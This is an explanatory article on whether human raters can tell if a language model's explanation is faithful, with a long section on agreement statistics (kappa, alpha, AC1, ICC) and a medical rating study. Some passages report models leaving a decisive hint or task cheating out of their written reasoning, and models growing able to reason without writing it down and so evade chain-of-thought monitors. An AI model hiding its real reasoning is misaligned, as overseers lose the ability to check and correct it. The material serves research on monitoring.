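# How Reliably Human Raters Can Judge Whether a Model's Explanation Is Faithful

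## What a faithful explanation is and why a rater cannot see it

Language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain their answers in prose. Users read these explanations to decide whether to rely on an answer, and researchers often ask people to score them. An explanation is faithful when it accurately reports what led the model to its output. It is disputed whether human raters can measure faithfulness at all.

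A simple experiment shows the difficulty. A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, and the model answers B. The researcher then repeats the question with an added hint that a professor thinks the answer is D. The model now answers D and writes a sensible-looking argument that never mentions the professor. Only the hint changed between the two runs, so if the switch recurs when the test is repeated, the hint caused it. Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran this test with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint changed the answer, the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

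Those models are old, but the behaviour persists. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested leading models for cheating on tasks in 2026, the models often left the cheating out of their written reasoning, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Someone who saw only the final answer and the argument for it would have had little evidence of the cheating.

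### Faithfulness, plausibility and the kinds of explanation

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separated two qualities that earlier work had often treated as one. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. The argument for D in the hint experiment is plausible but unfaithful. "I chose D because a professor did" would have been faithful, but many readers would have rated it lower because they considered it a poor reason.

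Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a model with an added component that learns to write explanations by imitating ones that people wrote. Training pushes the component to produce text that looks like a human reason, but nothing makes that text reflect how the model reached its decision. They worried most about settings such as a court, where a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real grounds. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be worse than none in such settings.

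Explanations come in several forms. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, works with three of them:

- A highlight marks the words in the input that mattered most to the prediction. Where each word gets a graded score, the display is a heatmap.
- A natural language explanation is a free-text reason, not restricted to words from the input.
- A chain of thought is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer.

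In one of Sun's fact-checking examples, the highlighted words might be "Rodney", "California" and "USA". This list is compact, but it cannot show that the model matched "Rodney" in the claim with "Rodney" in the evidence. Free text can describe that kind of connection, but it can also describe one the model never made. A model writes each word of a chain of thought using the words before it, so the text can be part of the computation that produces the answer. The model might also have given the same answer without that text, and a rater cannot tell which is true by reading it.

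Research on summarisation uses "faithful" differently, to mean that the source document supports everything in the summary. A rater can check this in principle, because both texts are available. Even so, raters drift from the definition. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether human labellers apply the strict rule that one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. Most benchmarks have only one human label per summary, so they had five language models judge each sentence separately and combined the verdicts in two ways. The minimum enforces the strict rule and the mean gives partial credit, so a three-sentence summary with one error scores 0 by the minimum and 0.67 by the mean. The human labels correlated better with the mean than with the minimum for all five models on two of four benchmarks, and for three of the five models on the other two.

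The correlations were modest throughout (0.47 for the mean and 0.39 for the minimum with the largest model on the biggest benchmark), and the sentence verdicts came from models, which make mistakes, so the manual check is stronger evidence. An annotator rechecked summaries that people had rated faithful but in which all five models had flagged the same sentence, and confirmed that 61 of the 78 flagged sentences were unsupported. The original raters had missed errors they could have found by reading the document, and a person judging whether an explanation is faithful to a model has no such document to read.

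### The argument against human judgment

Jacovi and Goldberg concluded from their distinction that people's opinions of an explanation should play no part in evaluating its faithfulness. Their argument takes up only a few lines of a short opinion piece, and it is easier to assess when spelled out.

To judge whether an explanation is faithful, a rater has to compare it with what the model did. A rater who already knew what the model did would not need the explanation. As Jacovi and Goldberg put it, "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary". A rater who does not know has to rely on a sense of how a competent reasoner would get from the question to the answer, so a high score measures plausibility, not faithfulness. Training a model on human labels of faithfulness has the same problem, because the labellers know no more about what the model did than the raters do.

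The argument also applies to some methods that look more objective. One is to compare a model's highlights with words that people marked beforehand as the right evidence. This rewards a model for using the evidence a person would have used, but when a model makes a mistake for a silly reason, a faithful explanation should show that reason. Another is to check whether users make better decisions when they see the explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg answer this with an imaginary system whose heatmaps mark random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the better-looking heatmaps, and their decisions would improve, even though none of the heatmaps would show what the model relied on. The system would have what Sun calls utility, meaning that it helps users reach a goal, but it would not be faithful at all.

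One step in the argument is too strong because it treats knowledge of the model as all or nothing. The researcher in the hint experiment does not understand the model deeply, but knows that it answers B without the hint. That is enough to find fault with an explanation that leaves the hint out, and a rater who saw both answers side by side could find the same fault. A rater who has watched a model answer a hundred questions, and noticed that it nearly always picks the longest option, also knows something that no single explanation would reveal. Explanations are still useful to a rater with this partial knowledge, who can check them against something other than plausibility.

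So the argument applies fully to raters who see one question, one answer and one explanation, as physicians scoring a chatbot's medical advice usually do, for example. It weakens as raters see more interventions or more of the model's behaviour.

A rater who sees only the text can sometimes tell that an explanation is incomplete, as when a chain of thought concludes B and the model then answers C. Invalid steps are harder to interpret. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a study of grade-school mathematics, found that correct answers often come with invalid reasoning, especially on harder problems. The model may have made the written mistake and recovered by luck, in which case the chain is a faithful record of bad reasoning, or it may have reached the answer by a route it did not write down. A careful rater can spot the invalid step but cannot tell from the text which of these happened.

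Plausibility and faithfulness may still be related. If convincing explanations were mostly faithful, ratings would be a rough measure of faithfulness. Testing this would require explanations whose faithfulness is known by other means. Agreement among raters would not be enough, because people who share an idea of good reasoning will also agree about a good rationalisation. Their ratings can therefore be reliable (consistent with one another) without being valid (measuring faithfulness).

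A rater can also go wrong when the explanation is faithful by construction. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) studies two-part systems in which a selector picks out some words and a predictor decides from those words alone. Because the highlighted words are the predictor's only input, the field had accepted them as a faithful explanation. But the selector can make the decision itself and signal it through its choice of words, for instance by highlighting words near the start of the text for one answer and near the end for another. A reader who sees "disappointed" highlighted in a film review will assume that the word's meaning counted, even if only its position did.

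To test whether such codes were possible in practice, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier on the positions of the highlighted words, without the words themselves. On film reviews, it predicted the system's verdict 69% of the time for one design and 54% for another, where chance would give 50%. They acknowledge that this does not prove the predictors used the positions, but it does mean the highlights carried information that no reader would look for. They argue that an explanation has two parts, a causal account of what happened and the intentions that people read into it, and that guaranteeing the causal account does not ensure that people read the right intentions into it.

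### A precedent in people

Psychologists had already found a version of this problem in people. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes experiments in which researchers knew what had influenced people's behaviour and asked them to explain it. In one, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They favoured the pair on the far right over the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but none gave position as a reason, and when the experimenters asked about it directly, nearly all denied that it had played any part.

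Other experiments in the review are more relevant to raters because they included observers who had not taken part. The observers heard a description of the situation and guessed what would influence a person in it. Their guesses closely resembled the participants' reports about themselves, including reports that were wrong. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that the participants, like the observers, had picked a cause that fitted common theories about what usually makes people like a job applicant or prefer a product, rather than observing their own reasoning. Such reports are correct when the theory happens to be correct, but the person giving them cannot feel whether they are right or wrong.

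If the explainer and the judge draw on the same theories, an explanation that sounds true to the judge is weak evidence that it is true. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of people giving reasons, so their explanations presumably draw on those theories too.

The parallel has limits. Later psychologists objected that Nisbett and Wilson had relied mostly on reports given after the fact. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people who think aloud during a task give much better evidence about what they are doing than people who explain themselves afterwards. A chain of thought is more like thinking aloud than explaining afterwards, at least on problems that the model cannot solve without writing. Work on automated monitoring gives this some support. Emmons and colleagues (2025), cited in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, found that models struggle to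 evade a monitor on tasks that require a chain of thought. How much trust a chain of thought deserves therefore depends partly on whether the model needed it to solve the problem.

### Counterfactual tests and their limits

Nisbett and Wilson could call the shoppers' reports wrong because they controlled the display. Researchers usually test models in a similar way, using counterfactual tests in which they change or remove one element and check whether the model's output changes. The hint experiment is one such test. Another is to cut a chain of thought short, or insert an error into it, and see whether the final answer changes.

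The procedure for testing highlights is called erasure. Marking certain words as important implies that deleting them will change the model's decision and that deleting the unmarked words will not. Researchers test this with two scores, neither of which depends on anyone's opinion of the highlight. In an invented example, a model gives 90% probability to the verdict "false" for some claim. When the highlighted words are deleted, the probability falls to 40%, and this drop of 50 points is the highlight's comprehensiveness. When only the highlighted words are kept, the probability is 85%, just 5 points lower than with the full text, so the highlight has good sufficiency.

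These tests replace the rater's intuition with an observation, but that observation covers less than the word "faithful" suggests. Failing a test can be strong evidence against an explanation, but passing is only weak evidence for it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that, in tests that compare similar inputs, one counterexample disproves faithfulness, while proving it would require checking a vast number of cases, perhaps every possible input. They add that strict faithfulness is probably unattainable. An explanation is shorter than the process it describes, so it omits details that will matter on some input. They wanted researchers to measure how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, instead of asking whether it is faithful.

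Erasure also assumes that each part of the input contributes independently, which is often false. If a review contains both "dreadful" and "awful", deleting just one may leave the model's verdict unchanged, and someone reading the test naively would conclude that neither word mattered. Deletion can also leave a garbled sentence unlike anything in the model's training, so the output may change because the text is strange rather than because the deleted word was important.

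A deeper limit is that counterfactual tests observe only behaviour. Two models can give the same outputs on every input tried but reach them differently. Jacovi and Goldberg note that to use outputs as evidence about reasoning, researchers have to assume that models which make the same predictions reason in the same way. They present this as an assumption underlying existing tests, without arguing that it is true. In the hint experiment, the test establishes that the professor's opinion made a difference, but not how. The model may have deferred to authority, or the hint may have led it to reconsider D, which it had dismissed too quickly, and then find the argument it wrote down. In the second case, the written argument is incomplete but not fabricated.

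Researchers are still examining the tests for chains of thought, and part of Sun's thesis is a framework for checking whether existing faithfulness metrics are reliable. Even so, a counterfactual test is better evidence than an impression of the text, because it establishes at least one relevant fact about an explanation that researchers can compare with human ratings.

### Reasoning that models do not write down

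All of this assumes that the model's reasoning is somewhere in the text, even if the text is unreliable. That assumption became less safe in 2026. AISI's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) presents evidence from the institute's pre-release tests of models that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

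The most important finding for raters comes from tests in which models had to solve mathematics problems without writing any working. The institute graded the problems by estimating how long they would take a student who is strong at competition mathematics, though the models themselves take less time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news account of the tests, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). The best earlier model in the tests solved problems rated at about 6 minutes.

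The trend seems to come from the same improvements that make models better in general. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined which stages of a model's development affect its ability to reason without a chain of thought. Models that predict text more accurately after their initial training (those with lower perplexity) are better at it, and so are models with certain architectural changes. Later stages, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, can increase the model's ability to control what its chain of thought contains. OpenAI calls the two abilities imperfect proxies for how well a monitor can follow a model but, based on them, expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable. Draganover's forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought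 monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence for the link between better text prediction and unwritten reasoning.

Written reasoning can still help detect misbehaviour. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors that read a model's chain of thought catch more than monitors that see only its actions, and that longer chains usually reveal more than short ones. But the monitor is usually another language model, and spotting one suspicious remark in a long text is easier than confirming that the text contains the reasons for an answer.

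The change removes one of the better reasons for a human rater who sees only the text to trust an explanation. When a model could not solve a hard problem without writing out its working, the problem's difficulty was evidence that the model had used that working. A model that can do mathematics that would take a student 40 minutes without writing anything down may still use its working when it writes some, but the rater can check every line, find no error, and still not know whether the answer depended on any of it.

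## What agreement statistics do and do not show

Most studies of human raters report how closely the raters agreed, using statistics such as kappa, alpha and intraclass correlation. These statistics compare ratings with other ratings, so researchers can calculate them without knowing which explanations were faithful. Studies report error rates far less often because calculating them requires that knowledge, which researchers usually lack.

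### Percentage agreement and the correction for chance

Percentage agreement is the share of items rated by both raters that they gave the same label. It can be very high even when the raters agree on none of the items of interest. Artstein, a computational linguist, gives the example of a text of over 19,000 tokens (roughly, words), about 200 of which are in passages where a gene is being renamed. If two annotators each marked 200 tokens with no overlap, they would still agree on about 98% of the text, because both left almost all of it unmarked.

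Most of the other statistics for labels correct for this with the same formula:

coefficient = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement equal to chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. The statistics differ mainly in how they estimate pₑ.

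**Cohen's kappa** estimates chance agreement (pₑ) from how often each rater uses each label. *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a chapter of the statistician Kilem Gwet's handbook, gives an invented example with 100 items. Raters A and B both choose category 1 for 35 items and category 2 for 40, so observed agreement (pₒ) is 0.75. Overall, A uses category 1 for 55 items and B uses it for 40. If their choices were unrelated, both would pick category 1 with probability 0.55 × 0.40 = 0.22 and category 2 with probability 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.27. pₑ is therefore 0.49, and kappa is (0.75 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.51. The raters achieved about half of the agreement possible beyond chance.

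**Fleiss' kappa** measures agreement among three or more raters by counting the pairs of raters who agree on each item. If four of five raters call an explanation faithful and one calls it unfaithful, 6 of the 10 pairs agree, so agreement on that item is 0.6. When m raters label an item and nⱼ of them choose label j, agreement on the item is the sum of nⱼ(nⱼ − 1) over the labels, divided by m(m − 1). The average over all items is pₒ. Chance agreement, pₑ, is the sum of the squared label frequencies, so if 70% of all the labels are "faithful", pₑ is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. For two raters, Fleiss' kappa equals Scott's pi, an older statistic that pools the raters' label frequencies, whereas Cohen's kappa keeps them separate.

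**Krippendorff's alpha** starts from disagreement. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, gives its general form:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the whole set. With labels, a pair counts as 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. With numerical scores, researchers can use the squared difference (*krippendorffsalpha*, a guide to a software package), so a 4 and a 5 count as 1, and a 1 and a 5 count as 16. Alpha works for any number of raters and can be calculated when some ratings are missing, so it is popular in studies where no rater sees every item. When two raters label every item, alpha is almost identical to Scott's pi, as the algebra in Gwet's chapter shows, although *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a survey of agreement measures, equates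 it with Cohen's kappa.

**Gwet's AC1** goes back to the first formula but estimates chance agreement in another way. With two labels, if π is the share of all ratings that use one of them, then

pₑ = 2π(1 − π)

For AC1 with q labels, pₑ is the sum of π(1 − π) over the labels, divided by q − 1. In the 100-item example, π is 0.475, so pₑ is 0.499 and AC1 is 0.50. Alpha and Scott's pi are also 0.50, and Cohen's kappa is 0.51. When both labels are common, the choice of coefficient makes little difference.

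### A real table with a rare label

It matters a great deal when one label is rare. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) built a tool that turns a coding model's internal activity into a short description of what the model is about to do, such as checking whether a word is a palindrome. They counted a description as faithful if it matched a non-trivial part of the code the model then wrote. A model judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, made these decisions in place of a human rater.

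To validate the judge, twelve people labelled 130 of the descriptions, with each person labelling 5, 10 or 15. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged the same 130 as a cross-check. These raters could check each description against code, a reference that someone reading a chain of thought doesn't have. The counts for people and GPT-5 follow, with the twelve people treated as one rater.

| | GPT-5: yes | GPT-5: not yes | Total |
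|---|---|---|---|
| **People: yes** | 121 | 1 | 122 |
| **People: not yes** | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| **Total** | 128 | 2 | 130 |

The two sides gave the same label to 121 + 1 = 122 descriptions, so percentage agreement is 122/130, or 93.8%.

People said yes to 122 of the 130 items and GPT-5 said yes to 128, so the agreement expected by chance is (122/130 × 128/130) + (8/130 × 2/130) = 0.9250. They agreed on 122 items, or 0.9385, which gives a Cohen's kappa of (0.9385 − 0.9250) / (1 − 0.9250) = 0.18. Two raters who said yes this often without looking at the descriptions would agree on about 120.2 items. People and GPT-5 agreed on 1.8 more than that, out of a possible 9.8.

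Of the 260 ratings, 250 were yes, so π is 0.9615 and chance agreement under AC1 is 2 × 0.9615 × 0.0385 = 0.074. AC1 is therefore (0.9385 − 0.0740) / (1 − 0.0740) = 0.93. By this estimate, chance accounts for fewer than 10 matching labels, compared with 120 by Cohen's method.

All three statistics are calculated correctly, but they measure different things. Percentage agreement measures how often the labels matched, which was nearly always. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeded the level expected from how often each side said yes, and here it barely did. AC1 stays close to percentage agreement because its estimate of chance agreement shrinks as one label comes to dominate. If the labels had been evenly split and agreement had still been 93.8%, kappa and AC1 would both have been 0.88.

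The choice of statistic depends on what the judge is for. Someone who wants to use GPT-5 to find unfaithful descriptions needs to know that it missed seven of the eight that people rejected. Comparing GPT-5 with Claude, and with an imaginary judge that calls every description faithful, shows which statistics reveal these misses.

| Compared with the human labels | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Always yes |
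|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected descriptions caught, of 8 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Percentage agreement | 93.8% | 96.2% | 93.8% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.17 | 0.69 | −0.03 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

A judge that never rejected anything would have the same percentage agreement as GPT-5 and a slightly higher AC1 (0.935 against 0.934). Kappa and alpha separate the useful judge from the other two.

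Kappa has its own weakness here because it depends on so few items. If GPT-5 had caught one more of the eight, kappa would have been 0.34, and if it had caught none, −0.01. A kappa from a table like this needs a confidence interval, and the table itself is more informative than any coefficient. Sen Sharma and colleagues printed enough counts for a reader to rebuild the table, but they emphasize the 97% match between Claude and people on yes verdicts and the agreement above 90% in every comparison, rather than the rejected descriptions.

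Advocates of AC1 regard the low values as a flaw in kappa. *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, which Gwet co-wrote, is a study of personality disorder diagnoses in which four pairs of clinicians agreed on schizoid personality disorder in 88% to 100% of cases. One pair had a kappa of only 0.565 but an AC1 of 0.757, and the paper treats AC1 as the more reasonable figure because it is in line with the percentage agreement. Kappa can mislead readers if they take a low value to mean that the raters often disagreed, but being in line with the percentage is a doubtful reason to prefer AC1 where the percentage is itself misleading.

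In a second case, Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested *ragR*, a software package for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. They used "faithful" to mean that the documents support a statement, as is common in summarisation research. In one of their tests, two annotators labelled 175 statements drawn from answers about a policy brief. The annotators agreed with each other on 95.4% of the statements, with a kappa of 0.62 and an AC1 of 0.95. The package's model judge agreed with them on 93.1% on average, with a kappa of −0.01 and an AC1 of 0.93.

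Rehman and colleagues call the judge's agreement very strong and say its near-zero kappa is expected when nearly every statement is supported. But the rarity of unsupported statements cannot fully explain the low kappa, because the two annotators faced the same rarity and still reached a kappa of 0.62 with each other. Rehman and colleagues also report that the judge and the annotators seldom identified the same statements as unsupported. The low kappa is therefore the more important result for anyone who wants the judge to find unsupported statements.

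### One rater and the average of a panel

When raters give scores, for instance from 1 to 5, researchers usually report an intraclass correlation (ICC). It starts from the idea that scores vary for three reasons: the items differ, some raters are stricter than others, and there is leftover error, such as a rater's mood or an idiosyncratic reading of one item. The ICC is the share of the variance that comes from the items. In the common version for raters drawn from a larger population, the value for one rater is

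ICC(2,1) = Vᵢₜₑₘ / (Vᵢₜₑₘ + Vᵣₐₜₑᵣ + Vₑᵣᵣₒᵣ)

where each V is a variance. Averaging the scores of k raters leaves the differences between items untouched and divides the other two variances by k:

ICC(2,k) = Vᵢₜₑₘ / (Vᵢₜₑₘ + (Vᵣₐₜₑᵣ + Vₑᵣᵣₒᵣ) / k)

The first digit in the brackets stands for the statistical model. The second is easy to overlook, but it tells the reader whether the figure applies to one rater or to an average. The Spearman-Brown formula converts between them. If r is the reliability of one rater and R the reliability of the average of k raters, then

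R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

and, in the other direction, r = R / (k − (k − 1)R). A single rater with a reliability of 0.20 is a poor instrument. The average of five such raters has a reliability of 0.56, and the average of twenty has 0.83. The formula assumes that the added raters are like the original ones and that their errors are independent.

Averaging ratings over a large panel can make very inconsistent raters look highly reliable. *Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment* reports accuracy scores from 265 people, with an ICC of 0.31 for one rater and 0.99 for the average of all 265. (The two figures come from slightly different versions of the ICC, but applying the Spearman-Brown formula to 0.31 also gives 0.99.) Both figures are correct, but only the 0.31 applies to a lone user deciding whether to believe something. *Faithful or Just Plausible* (2026) reports an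 ICC of 0.49 for the average of five clinicians rating medical answers, which corresponds to about 0.16 for one clinician.

The ICC can also show whether some raters are systematically stricter than others. If one rater always scores exactly one point below another, the ICC for consistency will be 1, but the ICC for absolute agreement will be lower. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both, since a gap between them indicates this kind of bias. The comparison can't detect a bias that all raters share, because neither ICC changes if everyone scores every explanation a point too high.

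### Where "fair", "moderate" and "substantial" come from

Researchers often describe agreement coefficients in words, most commonly using the scale from Landis and Koch (1977), *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. On this scale, a kappa up to 0.20 is "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect".

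Landis and Koch gave no derivation for the boundaries between their kappa categories. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which a neurologist in Winnipeg and another in New Orleans reviewed the same records for multiple sclerosis. The two neurologists chose the same one of four diagnoses for 43% of the 149 Winnipeg patients. Their kappa works out to 0.208, which falls between the top of "slight" (0.20) and the bottom of "fair" (0.21).

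Later authors have changed the scale to suit their preferences. Altman's version merges the two lowest grades into "poor" and replaces "substantial" with "good". *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* prints both versions side by side and notes that what counts as good agreement depends on how the ratings will be used. A kappa of 0.5 might be high enough for comparing the averages of two large sets of explanations but too low for deciding whether to trust a single explanation.

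Labels such as "moderate" also do not carry over from one statistic to another. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying the Landis and Koch labels to AC1, because values of AC1 and kappa are not comparable. The personality disorder study applied them to both, and the same pair of clinicians had "moderate" agreement by kappa and "substantial" agreement by AC1.

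Several competing scales exist for describing an ICC in words, so the adjective adds very little to the number and the kind of coefficient. The clinicians' ICC of 0.49 is "moderate" in the study that reports it, as it would be on Landis and Koch's scale for kappa. It is "poor" under the guideline by Koo and Li that *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* follows, where "moderate" starts at 0.5. It is "fair or good" under the scale by Rosner that *Intra- and Interday Reliability of Spine Rasterstereography* uses. *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)* attributes different boundaries to Koo and Li, under which 0.49 is "fair".

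### Why reliable ratings can still be wrong

Low reliability does limit how good ratings can be. The standard argument treats each score as X = T + E. T is the score that an item would receive on average over endless repetitions of the rating, and E is random error, unrelated to T or to anything else of interest. Reliability, r, is the share of the variance in X that comes from T. If F is the property that the researcher wants to measure, such as faithfulness, it follows that

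correlation(X, F) = correlation(T, F) × √r

Because a correlation cannot exceed 1, the scores cannot correlate with faithfulness more strongly than √r, where r is their reliability. The maximum is 0.70 for a reliability of 0.49 and 0.40 for a reliability of 0.16. Low reliability therefore limits how well the scores can measure faithfulness, whatever the raters were judging.

Textbooks call T the "true score", but T is only what the raters would say on average. The formula sets no minimum for the correlation between T and faithfulness, so that correlation can be anything, including zero.

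Two raters can agree perfectly and still be wrong about most of the explanations they label. Suppose both label ten explanations as faithful or unfaithful and, without realising it, judge by fluency. They call the five fluent explanations faithful and the five clumsy ones unfaithful, so percentage agreement is 100%, and kappa, alpha and AC1 are all 1. If counterfactual tests had already shown that the faithful explanations were two of the fluent ones and three of the clumsy ones, each rater would be right about four of the ten, and the kappa between either rater and the test results would be −0.2.

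Adding raters does not solve this, because averaging reduces individual error but not the bias that raters share. Suppose that fluency and faithfulness are unrelated, and that 10% of the variance in one rater's scores comes from real differences in faithfulness, 40% from differences in fluency, which every rater rewards equally, and 50% from individual error. The reliability of one rater is 0.50, because the fluency component counts as a stable difference between items. The average of ten raters has a reliability of 0.91, which is excellent on most scales. But the correlation with faithfulness rises only from 0.32 with one rater to 0.43 with ten, and an infinitely large panel would reach only 0.45.

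Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL*, write that agreement studies work on the assumption that data are reliable if the people labelling them can be shown to agree. James, drawing on their work, stresses that such agreement does not establish that the labels measure the right thing. Methodologists know this well, although the way people report agreement tends to obscure it. James lists several ways in which agreement can rise for bad reasons: guidelines that are too simple, tight deadlines that push people towards quick rules of thumb, and groups of experts who share a background and its biases. A guideline such as "mark the explanation unfaithful if it contains a logical error" would probably raise agreement about faithfulness a good deal, even though a faithful explanation can contain a logical error.

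Disagreement is also ambiguous, because it may mean that nobody can do the task or that one rater noticed something the others missed, and the coefficient is the same in both cases. Only an outside standard can distinguish these cases. Researchers who have one can replace one of the raters with it. Kappa then measures accuracy, though sensitivity and specificity (the shares of flawed and of sound items that a rater classifies correctly) are easier to interpret.

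### Agreement after discussion or after dropping items

All of these calculations assume that the raters worked independently. Many projects instead let raters discuss their disagreements and then calculate agreement on the revised labels. *Beyond Agreement* (Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger, 2025) describes one such project by Nahum and colleagues, in which two experts labelled texts as factually consistent or inconsistent. Fleiss' kappa was 0.486 when the experts worked separately and rose to 0.851 after they discussed every disagreement.

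The discussion may well have improved the labels, since one expert could point out a detail the other had overlooked, and that is a good reason to include discussion when building a dataset. But the 0.851 mainly shows that the two experts resolved most of their disagreements when they tried to. If they had resolved all of them, kappa would have been 1, however poor their reasoning. The more confident expert may have prevailed, or both may have adopted a convenient rule. The figure also can't be used to predict how a third expert, working alone, would label the same texts.

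Confusing the experts' agreement before discussion (0.486) with their agreement after it (0.851) can change a conclusion. Thomas and colleagues reproduce a table that compares the 0.851 with kappas of 0.706 for GPT-4 and 0.750 for PaLM 2, two older language models, and describes GPT-4 as close to the experts. But the models' kappas measure how well each model agreed with itself across different prompts, with no discussion stage. Before discussion, the experts agreed less well than either model did. The experts had a harder task, because they saw only the examples on which a group of models had disputed the original label. Their 0.486 therefore probably understates how well they would agree on ordinary texts. A fair comparison would use independent labels from everyone on the same items.

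Dropping disputed items changes agreement statistics more drastically. In the example from Gwet's chapter, the raters disagreed on 25 of 100 items and had a kappa of 0.51. If the researchers discarded those 25 as ambiguous, the remaining 75 would show perfect agreement. Even two people who labelled items by coin toss, and so agreed on only about half of them, would show perfect agreement if the researchers dropped the other half.

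Researchers sometimes have good reasons to discard items on which raters disagree, for instance when a question makes no sense. But any later result then applies only to the remaining items, which are the easy ones. This loss may be worse than usual for judgments of faithfulness. If one rater responds to how convincing an explanation sounds and the other notices that it does not fit the model's behaviour, they will disagree on the plausible but unfaithful explanations that the study most needs to keep.

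Measuring agreement before annotators discuss their labels takes little extra work. Rehman and colleagues told their two annotators not to discuss any labels until both had finished, and calculated agreement from those independent labels. Researchers who also want a single agreed set of labels can hold the discussion afterwards, report the agreement from before the discussion, and state how many items they removed and why.

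## Physicians and lay people rating chatbots' medical answers

The clinicians' ICC of 0.49 comes from *Faithful or Just Plausible*, a medical study in which five physicians and ten lay people scored answers from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5. The researchers also ran counterfactual tests, on separate questions, to check whether the reasons these chatbots gave affected their answers. The abstract describes the ratings as "physician assessments of explanation faithfulness", but the survey did not ask the physicians about faithfulness.

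### What the raters saw and how they scored it

The researchers took 30 random posts from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where people put medical questions to doctors. They gave each post to each chatbot and asked for a concise answer. All fifteen raters scored all 90 answers in shuffled order, and could see the original post but not the models' names. The raters therefore read short advice of the kind a patient might receive, without any chain of thought.

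Most of the physicians were residents (doctors still in specialist training), and their median experience was about five years. The lay raters were about 25 years old on average, and nine of the ten lived in Europe. The two groups used different scales, all running from 1 to 5.

| Mean score | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physicians** | | | |
| Logical consistency | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
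| Medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Appropriateness of urgency | 3.97 | 3.50 | 3.43 |
| Potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| **Lay people** | | | |
| Actionability | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |

The physicians rated the models clearly apart on completeness, where the best and worst differed by 1.21 points, and on accuracy, where the gap was 0.54. On logical consistency the gap was only 0.08, well within the margin of error. Physicians can check accuracy and completeness against their medical knowledge. Logical consistency is the scale closest to reasoning, but raters can judge it only from the text, and all three models write coherent text. If the models reached their advice in different ways, the consistency ratings did not show it.

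Lay raters scored trustworthiness on a scale that came with the question "Does it sound reliable and believable?", which is nearly a definition of plausibility. Their trust scores barely differed between models, although the physicians thought ChatGPT's answers were more accurate and less likely to do harm. On the other two scales, lay people found ChatGPT's answers the most actionable and Gemini's easier to understand than ChatGPT's. These differences, shown in the appendix table, are too large to attribute to sampling error, but the main text says that lay ratings generally differed little between models.

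The physicians could also flag invented facts and "silent error corrections". In research on chains of thought, a silent error correction usually means a mistake that a model later fixes without acknowledging it, so this item was the one most directly about the model's reasoning. Each physician judged 90 answers, for 450 judgments in all. The published percentages work out to one flag for an invented fact and eight for a silent correction. These low counts are hard to interpret because a short answer with no working leaves little room for a visible mistake and correction.

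### How little one rater's score reveals

The panel of ten lay people had an ICC of 0.50, and the panel of five physicians had an ICC of 0.49. The reliability of a single rater is therefore only about 0.09 for lay people, compared with 0.16 for physicians.

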